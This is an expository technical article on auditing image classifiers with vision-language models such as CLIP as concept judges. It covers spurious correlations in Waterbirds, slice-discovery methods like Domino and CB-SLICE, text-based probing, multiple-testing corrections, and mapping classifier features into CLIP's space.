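# Auditing image classifiers with natural-language concepts: how far a vision-language model can be trusted as the judge

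## What a concept audit measures and what the judge does in it

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "waterbird". A concept audit checks the classifier against concepts, which are visual properties that people can put into words, such as snow in the background, wheels, or a metallic surface. An auditor may want to know whether the classifier makes more mistakes on images with snow, or whether its internal calculations reflect the presence of wheels. Both questions require knowing which images contain snow or wheels. People can check the images themselves, but researchers have also begun to use a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text together. The VLM is then the judge, meaning that the auditor takes its output as the reference for what an image or an internal feature contains.

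### What an average hides

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study a classifier that relies on the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The link between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but is not part of what makes a bird a waterbird.

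They then trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, in the usual way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

Both figures are correct, and the group sizes explain why they don't conflict. *ExMap* (2024) lists the training set as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues weighted their average by these proportions, which roughly match those of any test set from the same source as the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the total, so a classifier that got every one of them wrong would lose 1.2 points of average accuracy, which few people would notice.

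*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the background influences predictions, for a different Waterbirds classifier. The experiment blanked out the regions that the classifier had kept as relevant and tested it on the rest of each image. Accuracy stayed at 90.6% and 97.3% in two of the four groups and fell to 30.3% and 34.5% in the other two. We would expect this split if the background often determines the prediction, although the masks came from the classifier itself and may have left parts of the bird visible.

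### Why people do not simply label everything

Every image in Waterbirds has a background label because the dataset's makers chose the backgrounds. Ordinary photo collections have no such labels, and adding them takes a lot of work. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) added labels for sixteen factors, including pose, lighting and background, to 50,000 validation images and 12,000 training images from ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class and marked which factors set it apart. This took nearly a million yes-or-no decisions, and most images still had only one annotator.

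The labels showed a pattern in the mistakes that average accuracy could not. One vision transformer, a type of image network, had an average accuracy of 84%, but unusual texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subtypes of a class turned up 2.02 to 2.11 times as often among its mistakes as among the images overall.

But the work covered only sixteen factors. One of them, "background", means that the background differs from the typical one, and annotators ticked it for 35,467 of the 50,000 validation images. The tick does not record whether the difference is snow, a beach or a kitchen. The annotators' free-text notes sometimes do, but an auditor who wants a reliable count of images with snow needs people to go through the images again.

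Machine labelling costs far less than human labelling. *The Label Imitation Game* (2026) reports a total cost of $1.18 for labelling the objects in four detection datasets with one model. Those labels are boxes around objects, not concept tags, so the figure is only a rough guide to the price of an audit. Still, the low cost explains why auditors accept a judge that makes mistakes.

### Encoder and head

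Most image classifiers divide into two parts. The encoder turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, the features (also called the embedding). The head turns the features into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, write the classifier as the one function applied after the other:

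prediction scores = head(encoder(image))

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) examines a ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet50, trained to sort images into ten classes such as truck, cat and frog. Its encoder outputs 512 numbers, and its head is a single linear layer that computes ten weighted sums of them. Where to split the network into encoder and head is partly a choice, and the paper also tests another split.

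The division between encoder and head matters because a mistake can start in either. The encoder may fail to register a truck's wheels, or it may register them and the head may give them the wrong weight. But the 512 numbers have no names, so nobody can look up the one for wheels.

### CLIP as a judge

CLIP is the VLM that Mangal and Hu and their colleagues used. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both produce vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length, so that one can compare an image with a sentence. The comparison uses cosine similarity:

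cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so the value depends only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

In each training step, CLIP receives a batch of N = 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives an N × N grid. Training raises the N values that belong to real pairs and lowers the other N² − N. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the loss as symmetric, since the model has to find the right text for each image and the right image for each text, with no supervision beyond which items belong together. CLIP gets no separate label for snow in a photograph, so it can learn about snow only as far as the word helps to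 match captions with pictures. It presumably learns little about properties that captions seldom mention.

To use CLIP on a concept, the auditor needs a concept vector. One caption would do in principle, but a concept has many possible captions and each gives a slightly different vector. Mangal and colleagues therefore take the mean:

concept vector = (vector of caption 1 + … + vector of caption n) / n

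*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei et al., 2023) builds a concept vector for a phrase such as "red food" by inserting the phrase into templates like "a photo of …" and averaging the resulting vectors. An image's concept score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the concept vector.

The wording of a prompt measurably affects CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues point out that a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one a bird and one a machine, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets is a dog. They found that putting class names into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points over the bare names, and that averaging 80 templates added a further 3.5 points. These results are for class names, but an auditor should expect wording to matter for concepts too.

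Comparing images with captions also allows zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes without labelled examples of those classes. One writes a caption for each class, computes the cosine similarity between the image and each caption, and picks the class whose caption is most similar. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, about the same as the original ResNet50 after training on 1.28 million labelled images. Mangal and colleagues replaced the classes with concepts. If an image is closer to "metallic" than to "ears", they count metallic as the stronger concept.

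Comparing scores is safer than reading a single score as a probability. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) scaled CLIP's vectors to length 1 and found an average distance of 1.18 between images and their human-written captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity is 1 − d²/2, where d is the distance, so a distance of 1.18 corresponds to a similarity of only about 0.30. A score of 0.3 for "snow" could therefore be a strong match. The auditor has to compare it with the scores of other concepts, or find a cut-off using images whose content is known.

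### Models that answer in words

The term VLM also covers generative models, which produce text. *Reducing Annotation Burden in Physical Activity Research Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts CLIP and the generative model LLaVA in the same broad class and notes that both learn from large sets of image-text pairs. Developers increasingly add a second stage of training on better data labeled by a larger model such as GPT-4.

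With a generative VLM, the auditor shows the model an image, asks "Is there snow in the background?" and reads the answer. The question can be more exact than a caption, for instance about where the snow is, and a yes or no needs no cut-off. But each new question requires running the model on all the images again. With CLIP, the auditor can store the image vectors on disk, so a new concept requires only one text encoding and a simple calculation per image. Unlike a written answer, CLIP also provides a vector space in which the auditor can compare a concept with a classifier's features.

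A model's answer about an image is useful only if it depends on the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) calls it a "mirage" when a model has no image but gives an answer that sounds like a description of one, relying instead on the wording of the question or on regularities in its training data. *Mirage Probes* tests for this by asking the same question with and without the image and comparing the responses. An auditor can do the same before trusting a judge's tags.

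### Two questions an audit can ask

To find out which images the classifier fails on, the auditor divides the test images into slices, which are sets of images that share a concept, and measures the classifier's accuracy on each slice. The accuracy gap is the accuracy on images without the concept minus the accuracy on images with it. The judge's sensitivity is the share of images with the concept that it flags, and its specificity is the share of images without the concept that it leaves unflagged.

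The table applies these to the concept "land background" among the waterbirds in the Waterbirds test set. The group sizes come from *ExMap*, and the numbers in the other two rows are made up.

| Waterbird test images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 642 | 642 |
| Classifier is correct | 385 | 610 |
| Judge flags "land background" | 546 | 64 |

The classifier is right on 60% of the waterbirds on land and 95% of those on water, an accuracy gap of 35 points. The judge flags 546 of the 642 land backgrounds, a sensitivity of 85%, and leaves 578 of the 642 water backgrounds unflagged, a specificity of 90%. In a real audit, only the judge's flags would be available for most images, so the slice would consist of the 610 images it flagged, 64 of them wrongly.

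The table keeps to one class because combining classes can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues define an error slice as a set of images on which the error rate is far above that of the whole test set, whereas *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, compares images with and without an attribute inside a single class. The Waterbirds test set has 2,255 landbirds on each background, so a classifier that called every bird on land a landbird and every bird on water a waterbird would score 78% on all land images and 22% on all water images. Land would look like the easier background over both classes together, but among waterbirds alone, the classifier would get every image on land wrong and every image on water right.

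A concept audit can examine what a classifier's internal features represent, whether or not the classifier has made a mistake. The judge's task is then to interpret the output of the classifier's encoder. Moayeri and colleagues use an alignment map, a learned linear function plus a constant, to carry a classifier's features into CLIP's space, where they score them against concept vectors. For "in a tree", the classes with the highest average scores were ones that do often appear in trees. The scores for "indoors" also shifted markedly between ImageNet and ObjectNet, a test set of photographs from people's homes.

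Answering one question does not settle the other. A classifier's features may carry clear information about the background while its head does not use it, in which case there may be no accuracy gap. If there is a gap, it does not show whether the encoder or the head causes it.

### Three jobs for the model

A VLM or similar large model can do up to three jobs in an audit. The jobs have different requirements, so an auditor should know which ones a given result depends on.

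**Proposing concepts.** Someone has to propose a concept such as "land background" before an audit can test it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives this job to an agent, a model that plans and runs its own experiments. Given a classifier and a target such as "vase", the agent suggests attributes that the classifier may rely on and tests them. It then checks its conclusion on images with and without the attribute, and starts again if the conclusion does not hold up. Suggesting a wide range of concepts matters most here, because a wrong suggestion wastes only one test, while later steps will not find a concept that nobody suggested.

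To decide which images show a concept, the judge needs adequate sensitivity and specificity for each concept separately, since a judge that recognises snow may be poor at recognising rust. Its errors must also be largely independent of the classifier's. If both do poorly on dark photographs, for example, the judge will miss the land background in images that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier's performance on that slice will look better than it is. If the judge is given features instead of images, the alignment map must also be faithful.

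Hu and colleagues use CLIP's answer in place of the correct one to trace a classifier's mistakes. For each image the classifier got wrong, they compare the class CLIP assigns to the image with the class CLIP's text vectors assign to the classifier's features, once those features are mapped into CLIP's space. If the two classes differ, they blame the classifier's encoder; if they agree, they blame its head. They state that this assumes CLIP is right about the image and the mapping is of high quality.

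This requires more of CLIP than good average accuracy, because it has to be right on the images that another model got wrong. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports that one version of zero-shot CLIP averages 90.4% on Waterbirds but gets only 35.7% right in its worst group, compared with 60.0% for the ResNet50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained. CLIP could therefore be worse than the classifier under audit at labeling the hardest birds. It might still be quite good at telling land from water, which is all that tagging the backgrounds requires.

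## Choosing concepts and finding the images on which the classifier fails

An auditor can find where a classifier fails using only test images, their correct classes and the classifier's predictions. The auditor obtains concepts, uses them to divide the images into slices, compares the classifier's accuracy between slices, and describes any failure in words. Some methods start from a list of concepts and measure accuracy for each one, while others group the mistakes first and then look for words to describe them.

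### The choices at each step

Subject experts can write a list of concepts, but they will mostly list problems they already suspect. A language model can easily produce a longer list for any class, but that list is not based on the classifier's actual mistakes. Auditors can also take words from captions or written reports of the misclassified images. Those words relate to real mistakes, but they cannot describe a failure that never occurs in the test set.

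The auditor then decides which images show each concept, using a generative VLM or CLIP as the judge. With CLIP, the auditor can take the K images with the highest concept scores instead of choosing a cut-off, but these images tend to show the concept in its most obvious form and may not represent the other images that show it. Clustering groups images with similar vectors and needs no concepts, but the groups have no names. All of these methods assign some images wrongly, which distorts the accuracy gap.

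A chest X-ray example shows how to compare accuracy within a class. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, examined a classifier that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Among the images without effusion, the classifier got 12.6% wrong. Front-to-back X-rays made up 38.2% of these images but 55.4% of the mistakes. We can work out the error rates from these figures:

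front-to-back: 0.554 × 12.6% / 0.382 = 18.3%

other images: 0.446 × 12.6% / 0.618 = 9.1%

The accuracy gap is therefore about 9 points.

The last step is to name the failure, but several names can fit the same accuracy gap. Back-to-front X-rays are usually clearer, but the patient has to be well enough to stand. Front-to-back images are therefore likely to be blurrier and to show sicker patients, so "blurry", "front-to-back" and "too ill to stand" would all apply to many of the same images. These names suggest different repairs, and the accuracy figures alone are not enough to choose between them.

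### Grouping the mistakes first

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, group the images before they look for any words. Their algorithm, also called Domino, turns each image into a CLIP vector and fits a mixture model, which treats every image as a member of one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical vector and spread, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions. For one image, the quantity to maximise is the logarithm of this sum over all groups:

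Σ P(group) × P(vector | group) × [P(label | group) × P(prediction | group)]^γ

The auditor chooses γ. If it is 0, the model groups images that look alike and does not use the classifier's mistakes. If it is large, the groups share a type of mistake, such as landbirds classified as waterbirds, but the images in them may have little else in common.

To name a group of images, Domino averages their CLIP vectors and subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class. It then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose text vector has the highest dot product with the result. Without the subtraction, "bird" would score highly for almost any group of birds.

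Testing such a method requires known failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model does poorly. The data include ImageNet, chest X-rays, recordings of brain activity, and CelebA, which contains celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes. In some settings, the slice is rare, making up 1% to 10% of its class. In others, a concept correlates with the class. In the rest, up to 30% of the labels in the slice are wrong.

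Some of the models are trained networks with an accuracy gap of at least 10 points. A trained network may also fail on groups that nobody has labelled, and a method that found such a group would get no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated predictions in which the errors outside the known slice are random.

Domino and earlier methods were scored by precision-at-10, which takes the ten images a method assigns most strongly to a discovered slice and measures the share that belong to the known slice. Domino identified 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It still missed nearly two thirds of them, even though every test setting was certain to contain a failure.

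With trained models, CLIP vectors did no better than vectors from BiT, a network trained on images alone, although both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points. CLIP may therefore be more useful for naming groups of images than for forming them. The mixture model reached a mean precision of 0.639 on rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, about twice that of the next-best method. On correlation slices, however, it did worse than a baseline that sorts images by correct class and predicted class.

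This makes sense for a dataset like Waterbirds, where most waterbirds that a classifier labels as landbirds are probably shown on land. An auditor who suspects a spurious correlation should look at that simple sorting first.

Naming the slices was harder than grouping images into them. For photographs, Domino ranked the slice's correct name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%. That is far above chance for a list of thousands of phrases, but someone who reads only the top phrase will usually get the wrong name. Finding out whether people understand the slices requires a user study.

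Jain and colleagues use a simpler tool for the grouping, a linear support vector machine (SVM). They train one for each class to separate the CLIP vectors of images that the classifier got right from those of images that it got wrong. The SVM fits the flat boundary that best separates the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary runs from easy images to hard ones.

A flat boundary cannot fit many scattered mistakes, so if it predicts the mistakes on images not used to fit it, the mistakes probably have something in common. Jain and colleagues use this accuracy to measure how consistent a failure is. In their experiments, it rose with the strength of a correlation they had planted.

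They use captions to name the SVM's direction. They subtract the vector of a general caption, "a photo of a person", from the vector of a specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". They then scale the difference to length 1 and compare it with that direction. The captions at the two extremes of this comparison describe the hardest and easiest images.

One test used an age classifier trained on faces in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test set but 89% of the images that the SVM flagged as likely mistakes. Another test used twenty broad classes with five subclasses each, and most of one subclass was removed from each class's training data. The caption for the reduced subclass ranked first in 80% of the classes and in the top two in 95%. The captions covered only the five subclasses,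 so a random guess would have put the right one first 20% of the time, and the task was much easier than choosing among thousands of phrases.

The method finds only one direction per class, so it identifies only the most prominent failure. When they had no concept labels, Jain and colleagues tested a caption such as "a photo of a white cat on grass" on the images closest to it in CLIP's space. They checked by eye that these images matched the caption. An auditor should do the same, because CLIP is used to select both the caption and the images that test it, and the same error could affect both.

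### Starting from a list of concepts

Bias-to-Text, which Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier-to-Bias*, use as their baseline, lies between the two orders of work. It writes captions for the misclassified images, extracts common keywords, and then measures each keyword separately:

keyword score = CLIP similarity to misclassified images − CLIP similarity to correctly classified images

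A high score means that the keyword fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones, but it does not give the accuracy gap in percentage points. The auditor also needs the correct class of each image to know which ones the classifier got wrong.

Guimard and colleagues wanted a method for someone who has downloaded a classifier and has no labelled images. Their method starts with a written description of the task. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes attributes that might affect each class, such as lighting, and values for each attribute, such as day and night. It then writes a caption for each combination of class and value. A search retrieves 20 images per caption, either from the web through Bing or from CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned images, through CLIP. The caption serves as the label for both the class and the concept, and the classifier's accuracy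 on the images gives a score:

bias score = accuracy for this value − mean accuracy for the attribute's other values

A negative score means the classifier does worse when the value is present, which corresponds to a positive accuracy gap. The method found higher accuracy by day than by night for a ResNet50 on the class "minibus".

The main test compared the results with existing labels, the 40 attributes of CelebA and the 16 factors of ImageNet-X. Guimard and colleagues counted a bias as real if accuracy with and without the attribute differed by more than 5 points. The table gives the share of these known biases that each method found with the right direction, found with the wrong direction, or missed.

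| Classifier and labels | Method | Right direction | Wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceXFormer, CelebA | Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| FaceXFormer, CelebA | Retrieval from Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| FaceXFormer, CelebA | Retrieval from CC12M | 10.8% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet-X | Bias-to-Text | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet-X | Retrieval from Bing | 7.8% | 8.5% | 83.7% |
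| ResNet50, ImageNet-X | Retrieval from CC12M | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |

The new method finds more of the known biases than Bias-to-Text, but the two middle columns show that on ImageNet-X it gets the direction right only about half the time, no better than chance. This is partly due to the reference labels. ImageNet-X has only 50 validation images per class, so a factor that applies to a few of them can easily produce a 5-point difference by chance. The figures also depend on how closely a proposed concept has to match the name of a labelled one. With a looser matching rule, the Bing version found 22.7% of the CelebA biases with the right direction and 17.3% with the wrong one.

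Because the labels cover few concepts, Guimard and colleagues also had LLaVA tag the validation images with the proposed concepts and scored how well the resulting biases agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The new method scored 0.22 to 0.25 on CelebA, where Bias-to-Text scored 0.10, and 0.20 to 0.32 on ImageNet-X, where Bias-to-Text scored about 0.20.

In supplementary tests to find the source of the errors, LLaVA judged that only 38% to 46% of the images from Bing and CC12M showed both the intended class and the intended concept. Images of the wrong class are especially harmful because a classifier that labels them correctly is counted as wrong. For the ImageNet task, LLaVA found the intended class in 78% of the CC12M images and 89% of the Bing images.

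The retrieved images might also differ in style from the ones the classifier was trained on (domain shift). To test this, Guimard and colleagues retrieved images directly from CelebA and ImageNet. The results hardly changed, with 11.7% of the CelebA biases found in the right direction and 7.4% in the wrong one, so domain shift is probably not the main cause.

They then limited the search to images whose correct class was known. For the ResNet50, agreement with LLaVA rose from 0.28 to 0.40. The share of known biases found in the right direction fell from 8.3% to 5.2%, and the share in the wrong direction fell from 9.6% to 4.5%. An auditor who has class labels should therefore use them, although the method can run without them.

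### Text in place of images

If the classifier takes CLIP vectors as its input, an auditor can test it without images. Zhang and colleagues train a classifier on CLIP's image vectors and then give it text vectors for sentences such as "a photo of a gull on the ocean". They can write sentences for any combination of concepts, including ones with no available photographs.

It may seem strange that this works, since CLIP's image and text vectors lie far apart. But the difference between a matching image and text is roughly the same vector g for every pair. For a linear classifier with weights w, the score of an image vector x = y + g is

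w · x + b = w · y + w · g + b

where y is the matching text vector and b is a constant. If w is at right angles to g, then w · g = 0 and the image and the text get the same score. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for a linear classifier trained with a certain loss, provided that g is constant and at right angles to the directions in which the image vectors vary. Their measurements suggest that CLIP meets these conditions approximately.

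The transfer is imperfect. A linear classifier for 80 kinds of objects scored 67.9% on images and 54.3% on captions in macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each kind of object equal weight. Subtracting the average image vector from each image vector and the average text vector from each caption vector raised the caption score to 61.7%.

For an audit, it matters more whether results on text predict which slices are hard for the classifier. Across slices of Waterbirds, the results on text had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on images. For waterbirds on land, the predicted accuracy was 32.6% and the actual accuracy was 32.3%. In a dataset of coloured shapes, the classifier had seen only orange triangles and green squares in training. The results on text correctly predicted failures on green triangles and orange squares. They also predicted 50% accuracy on pink triangles, but the classifier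 was 99% accurate on images of them. Zhang and colleagues list the pink triangles among their correct discoveries, but the image results show that this prediction was a false alarm.

Text probing is therefore a good way to decide which photographs to collect, but the auditor should then confirm the failure on those photographs. The method does not apply directly to an ordinary ResNet, which has no input for a text vector. Zhang and colleagues also expect difficulty with properties that are hard to describe, such as texture or the orientation of an object.

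### What the 2026 methods change

The methods so far all take their words from a model other than the classifier, so the words may not describe what the classifier used. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then computes the class from those predictions alone. The auditor can change a predicted concept by hand and see what happens to the class.

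CB-SLICE first looks for the concepts that most affect the mistakes. For each misclassified image and each concept, it computes

(1 − c) × D(prediction with concept off, original prediction) + c × D(prediction with concept on, original prediction)

Here c is the predicted probability of the concept, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The method averages the result over the mistakes in each class and keeps the concepts with the highest values. It then clusters the misclassified images by their predictions for these concepts, using a mixture model that favours groups in which both the correct and the predicted concepts agree. To name a group, it finds the concepts that, if altered, would most change which images belong to it.

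On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE had a precision-at-10 of 0.78 or 0.83, depending on how the bottleneck model was trained, compared with 0.72 and 0.62 for Domino on the same models. The methods differed more in the share of a whole discovered slice that belonged to the known group, which was 0.70 and 0.76 for CB-SLICE and 0.17 and 0.24 for Domino. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, an older clustering method called GEORGE matched CB-SLICE's precision in one of the two versions.

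Some of this advantage may have little to do with concepts. Konforti and colleagues themselves attribute it partly to clustering only the misclassified images, whereas Domino clusters everything. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) also found, in a single preliminary run, that precision more than doubled for nearly all types of input after it switched from Domino's approach to clustering only the mistakes within each class. The change is simple enough for any auditor to try.

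CB-SLICE can give a group of errors a more specific name than a background label. In one group of landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The background alone does not explain these mistakes, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. By contrast, for one group of misclassified women in CelebA, Bias-to-Text produced the keyword "native" and Domino produced "man".

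CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models and needs complete, accurate concept labels. An auditor with an ordinary classifier would have to train a bottleneck model first, and that model's mistakes may differ from those of the original classifier.

The medical framework leaves the classifier unchanged and adds information about each image. It extends Domino to chest X-rays by joining the image vector to vectors for the written report and for metadata such as the patient's position. To explain a group of mistakes, it looks for words that are more distinctive of the misclassified images' reports and metadata than of those for correctly classified images of the same class.

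The experiments planted three kinds of failure: a correlation between a collapsed lung and medical devices, a shortage of side-view images, and wrong labels for front-view images. They repeated each kind 100 times with 1,000 training and 300 test images. The table gives the mean precision-at-10. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that show the attribute behind the failure.

| Information used | Correlation | Rare view | Wrong labels |
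|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Adding information does not always help. Metadata alone did best on the rare view because they record the view directly. Combining all three sources made no real difference for the correlation and scored below the baseline for wrong labels. The scores are somewhat optimistic because each run counted only the best of up to five slices, and an auditor who does not know the answer cannot tell which slice is best.

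### When the real cause is not on the list

In their supplementary results, Guimard and colleagues separate two reasons for missing a known bias. In the CelebA test with Bing, 9.9% of the known biases were missed even though the language model had proposed the concept, and another 70.9% were missed because it had not. On ImageNet-X, the model left out about 67%. These figures depend on the same name matching as before, but they suggest that the model's list of concepts is a bigger obstacle than the retrieval.

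When a method groups the mistakes first, a concept missing from the list is harder to notice. Domino returns the best phrase on its list even if none of them fits. In the X-ray example, it would probably return "blurry" if the list contained that word but nothing about the patient's position. The gap would be real, but an engineer might try to sharpen the images while the classifier kept relying on the patient's position. A related word can still be a useful clue. In the medical experiments with wrong labels for front views, the most distinctive word was "portable", and portable X-rays are usually front views.

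Published benchmarks provide little evidence about this risk. In all four datasets that Konforti and colleagues used, the labelled concepts included those behind the known failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino can give a false sense of security and recommend using it alongside standard tests on accurately labelled, representative data.

An auditor can at least estimate how many mistakes a named failure leaves unexplained. If the front-to-back X-rays had the same 9.1% error rate as the others, the overall error rate would fall from 12.6% to 9.1%, which would remove about 28% of the mistakes. The other 72% would be worth searching for a concept that the list lacks. Running both kinds of method also helps, because a cluster of mistakes can suggest a concept for the list, and a list can cover failures absent from the test set.

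### How many findings are due to chance

A longer list of concepts is less likely to omit one that matters, but it produces more false findings. Figures from Guimard and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many. Their language model proposed an average of 28.72 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about three per attribute, and the search retrieved 20 images for each concept. This estimate assumes that none of these concepts has any effect, that every image is retrieved correctly, and that the classifier is right 80% of the time whatever the image shows.

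With 20 images, each one is worth 5 points of accuracy. A concept therefore reaches the 5-point threshold as soon as the classifier gets one image more or one fewer right than its average for the attribute's other two values. Under the binomial distribution, this happens with a probability of 73%:

false findings per class: 28.72 × 0.73 ≈ 21

false findings for 1,000 classes: ≈ 21,000

A classifier that is right 95% of the time would still reach the threshold by chance for 52% of the concepts. This would help to explain why the directions on ImageNet-X were right only about half the time. It also casts doubt on many of the method's new discoveries. About 82% of the biases it detected on ImageNet-X matched no existing label. Guimard and colleagues confirmed some of them by other means, but 20 images are too few to support most of them individually.

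The usual remedy is to make the threshold depend on the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false finding by that number. To keep the risk of any false finding at 5% across the 29 or so concepts of a single class, each test is allowed a risk of about 0.17%. In the example, the bias score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the threshold rises from 5 points to roughly 34. For all 28,720 concepts, it would be roughly 52 points, which only very large failures would exceed. Using 500 images per concept instead of 20 would lower that 52-point threshold to about 10 points.

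The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits an audit whose results someone will check again. Methods that cluster the mistakes also need a check on new images, because they select groups partly for their high error rates, and some of those rates will be high by chance. If an auditor uses half the images to find five candidate groups and the other half to test them, the Bonferroni correction has to cover only five tests, each with a 1% risk of a false finding.

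## Reading the classifier's internal features through CLIP

To learn what an encoder has detected in an image, an auditor has to connect its unnamed features with concepts. The older method requires labelled examples. Someone collects images with and without wheels, for example, and fits a direction in feature space that separates the two groups. Text-to-concept, a method from Moayeri and colleagues, replaces these examples with CLIP's text encoder. It depends on a map that aligns the audited encoder's feature space with CLIP's.

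### Fitting the alignment map

The alignment map should turn the classifier's features for an image into CLIP's vector for the same image. The auditor runs a set of images through both encoders and chooses the matrix W and the vector b that minimise

average over images of ‖W · features(image) + b − CLIP(image)‖²

The map is fitted by ordinary least squares, with one linear regression for each number in CLIP's vector. Fitting it requires images but no labels. Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet's training images. In tests with another target model, a random fifth of those images or the images from a third of the classes were roughly enough.

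The map is linear so that it changes the content of the features as little as possible. A more flexible network might compute new properties from the features, and the auditor could then mistake those for properties the classifier had already computed.

One measure of the map is R², the share of the variation in CLIP's vectors that the map reproduces on new images. Another is retained accuracy, which uses the target model's own head:

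retained accuracy = accuracy of the target's head on mapped features / its accuracy on the target's own features

Retained accuracy is a model's accuracy on features mapped from another model, divided by its accuracy on its own features. If CLIP classified 70% of images correctly from its own vectors and 63% from mapped features, the retained accuracy would be 90%. Moayeri and colleagues found that mappings between many pairs of models had an R² above 0.6, and that features mapped from ImageNet classifiers to CLIP retained much of CLIP's accuracy. Mapping out of CLIP worked less well, probably because its vectors have fewer dimensions than most classifiers' features. Some vision transformers' features, when mapped to another model and classified with its head, gave higher accuracy than that model's own features, so retained accuracy also depends on how good the original features are.

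Both measures are averages, so a map can do well on them and still lose a particular concept. Moayeri and colleagues also trained a map to classify ImageNet images rather than to match CLIP's vectors. It was about 5 points more accurate on tasks related to ImageNet but about 11 points less accurate on unrelated ones, such as recognising textures or hair colour.

Before dividing by the vectors' lengths, the least-squares map's score for "wheels" is the dot product of the mapped features with the concept vector. Because the map is a set of linear regressions and the dot product is a weighted sum, the auditor would get the same result by using linear regression to predict CLIP's own "wheels" value from the classifier's features. A ResNet's "wheels" score is therefore a prediction of CLIP's score, and the word has only the meaning it has in CLIP.

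### How well the mapped features match concepts

Moayeri and colleagues first tested the mapped features on zero-shot classification. Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy on a task with 17 broad categories. On handwritten digits and house numbers, most models did only slightly better than chance. Training on ImageNet rarely requires a model to tell digits apart, so this failure suggests that the map does not add information that the features lack.

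Moayeri and colleagues tested individual concepts on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet images in ten classes. People have labelled each image for attributes such as wheels, wings and "metallic". The researchers mapped the features of a ResNet50 into CLIP's space and scored every image for 28 attributes. The average AUROC was 0.8, so an image with the attribute scored higher than an image without it about 80% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was at least 0.75 for 72% of the attributes. It was close to perfect for parts of objects and lowest for colours.

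An AUROC of 0.8 is good enough to rank images, but an auditor who tags them using a cut-off will make many errors. It is also an average over images from all ten classes, which matters for the objection below.

### Writing expectations as rules

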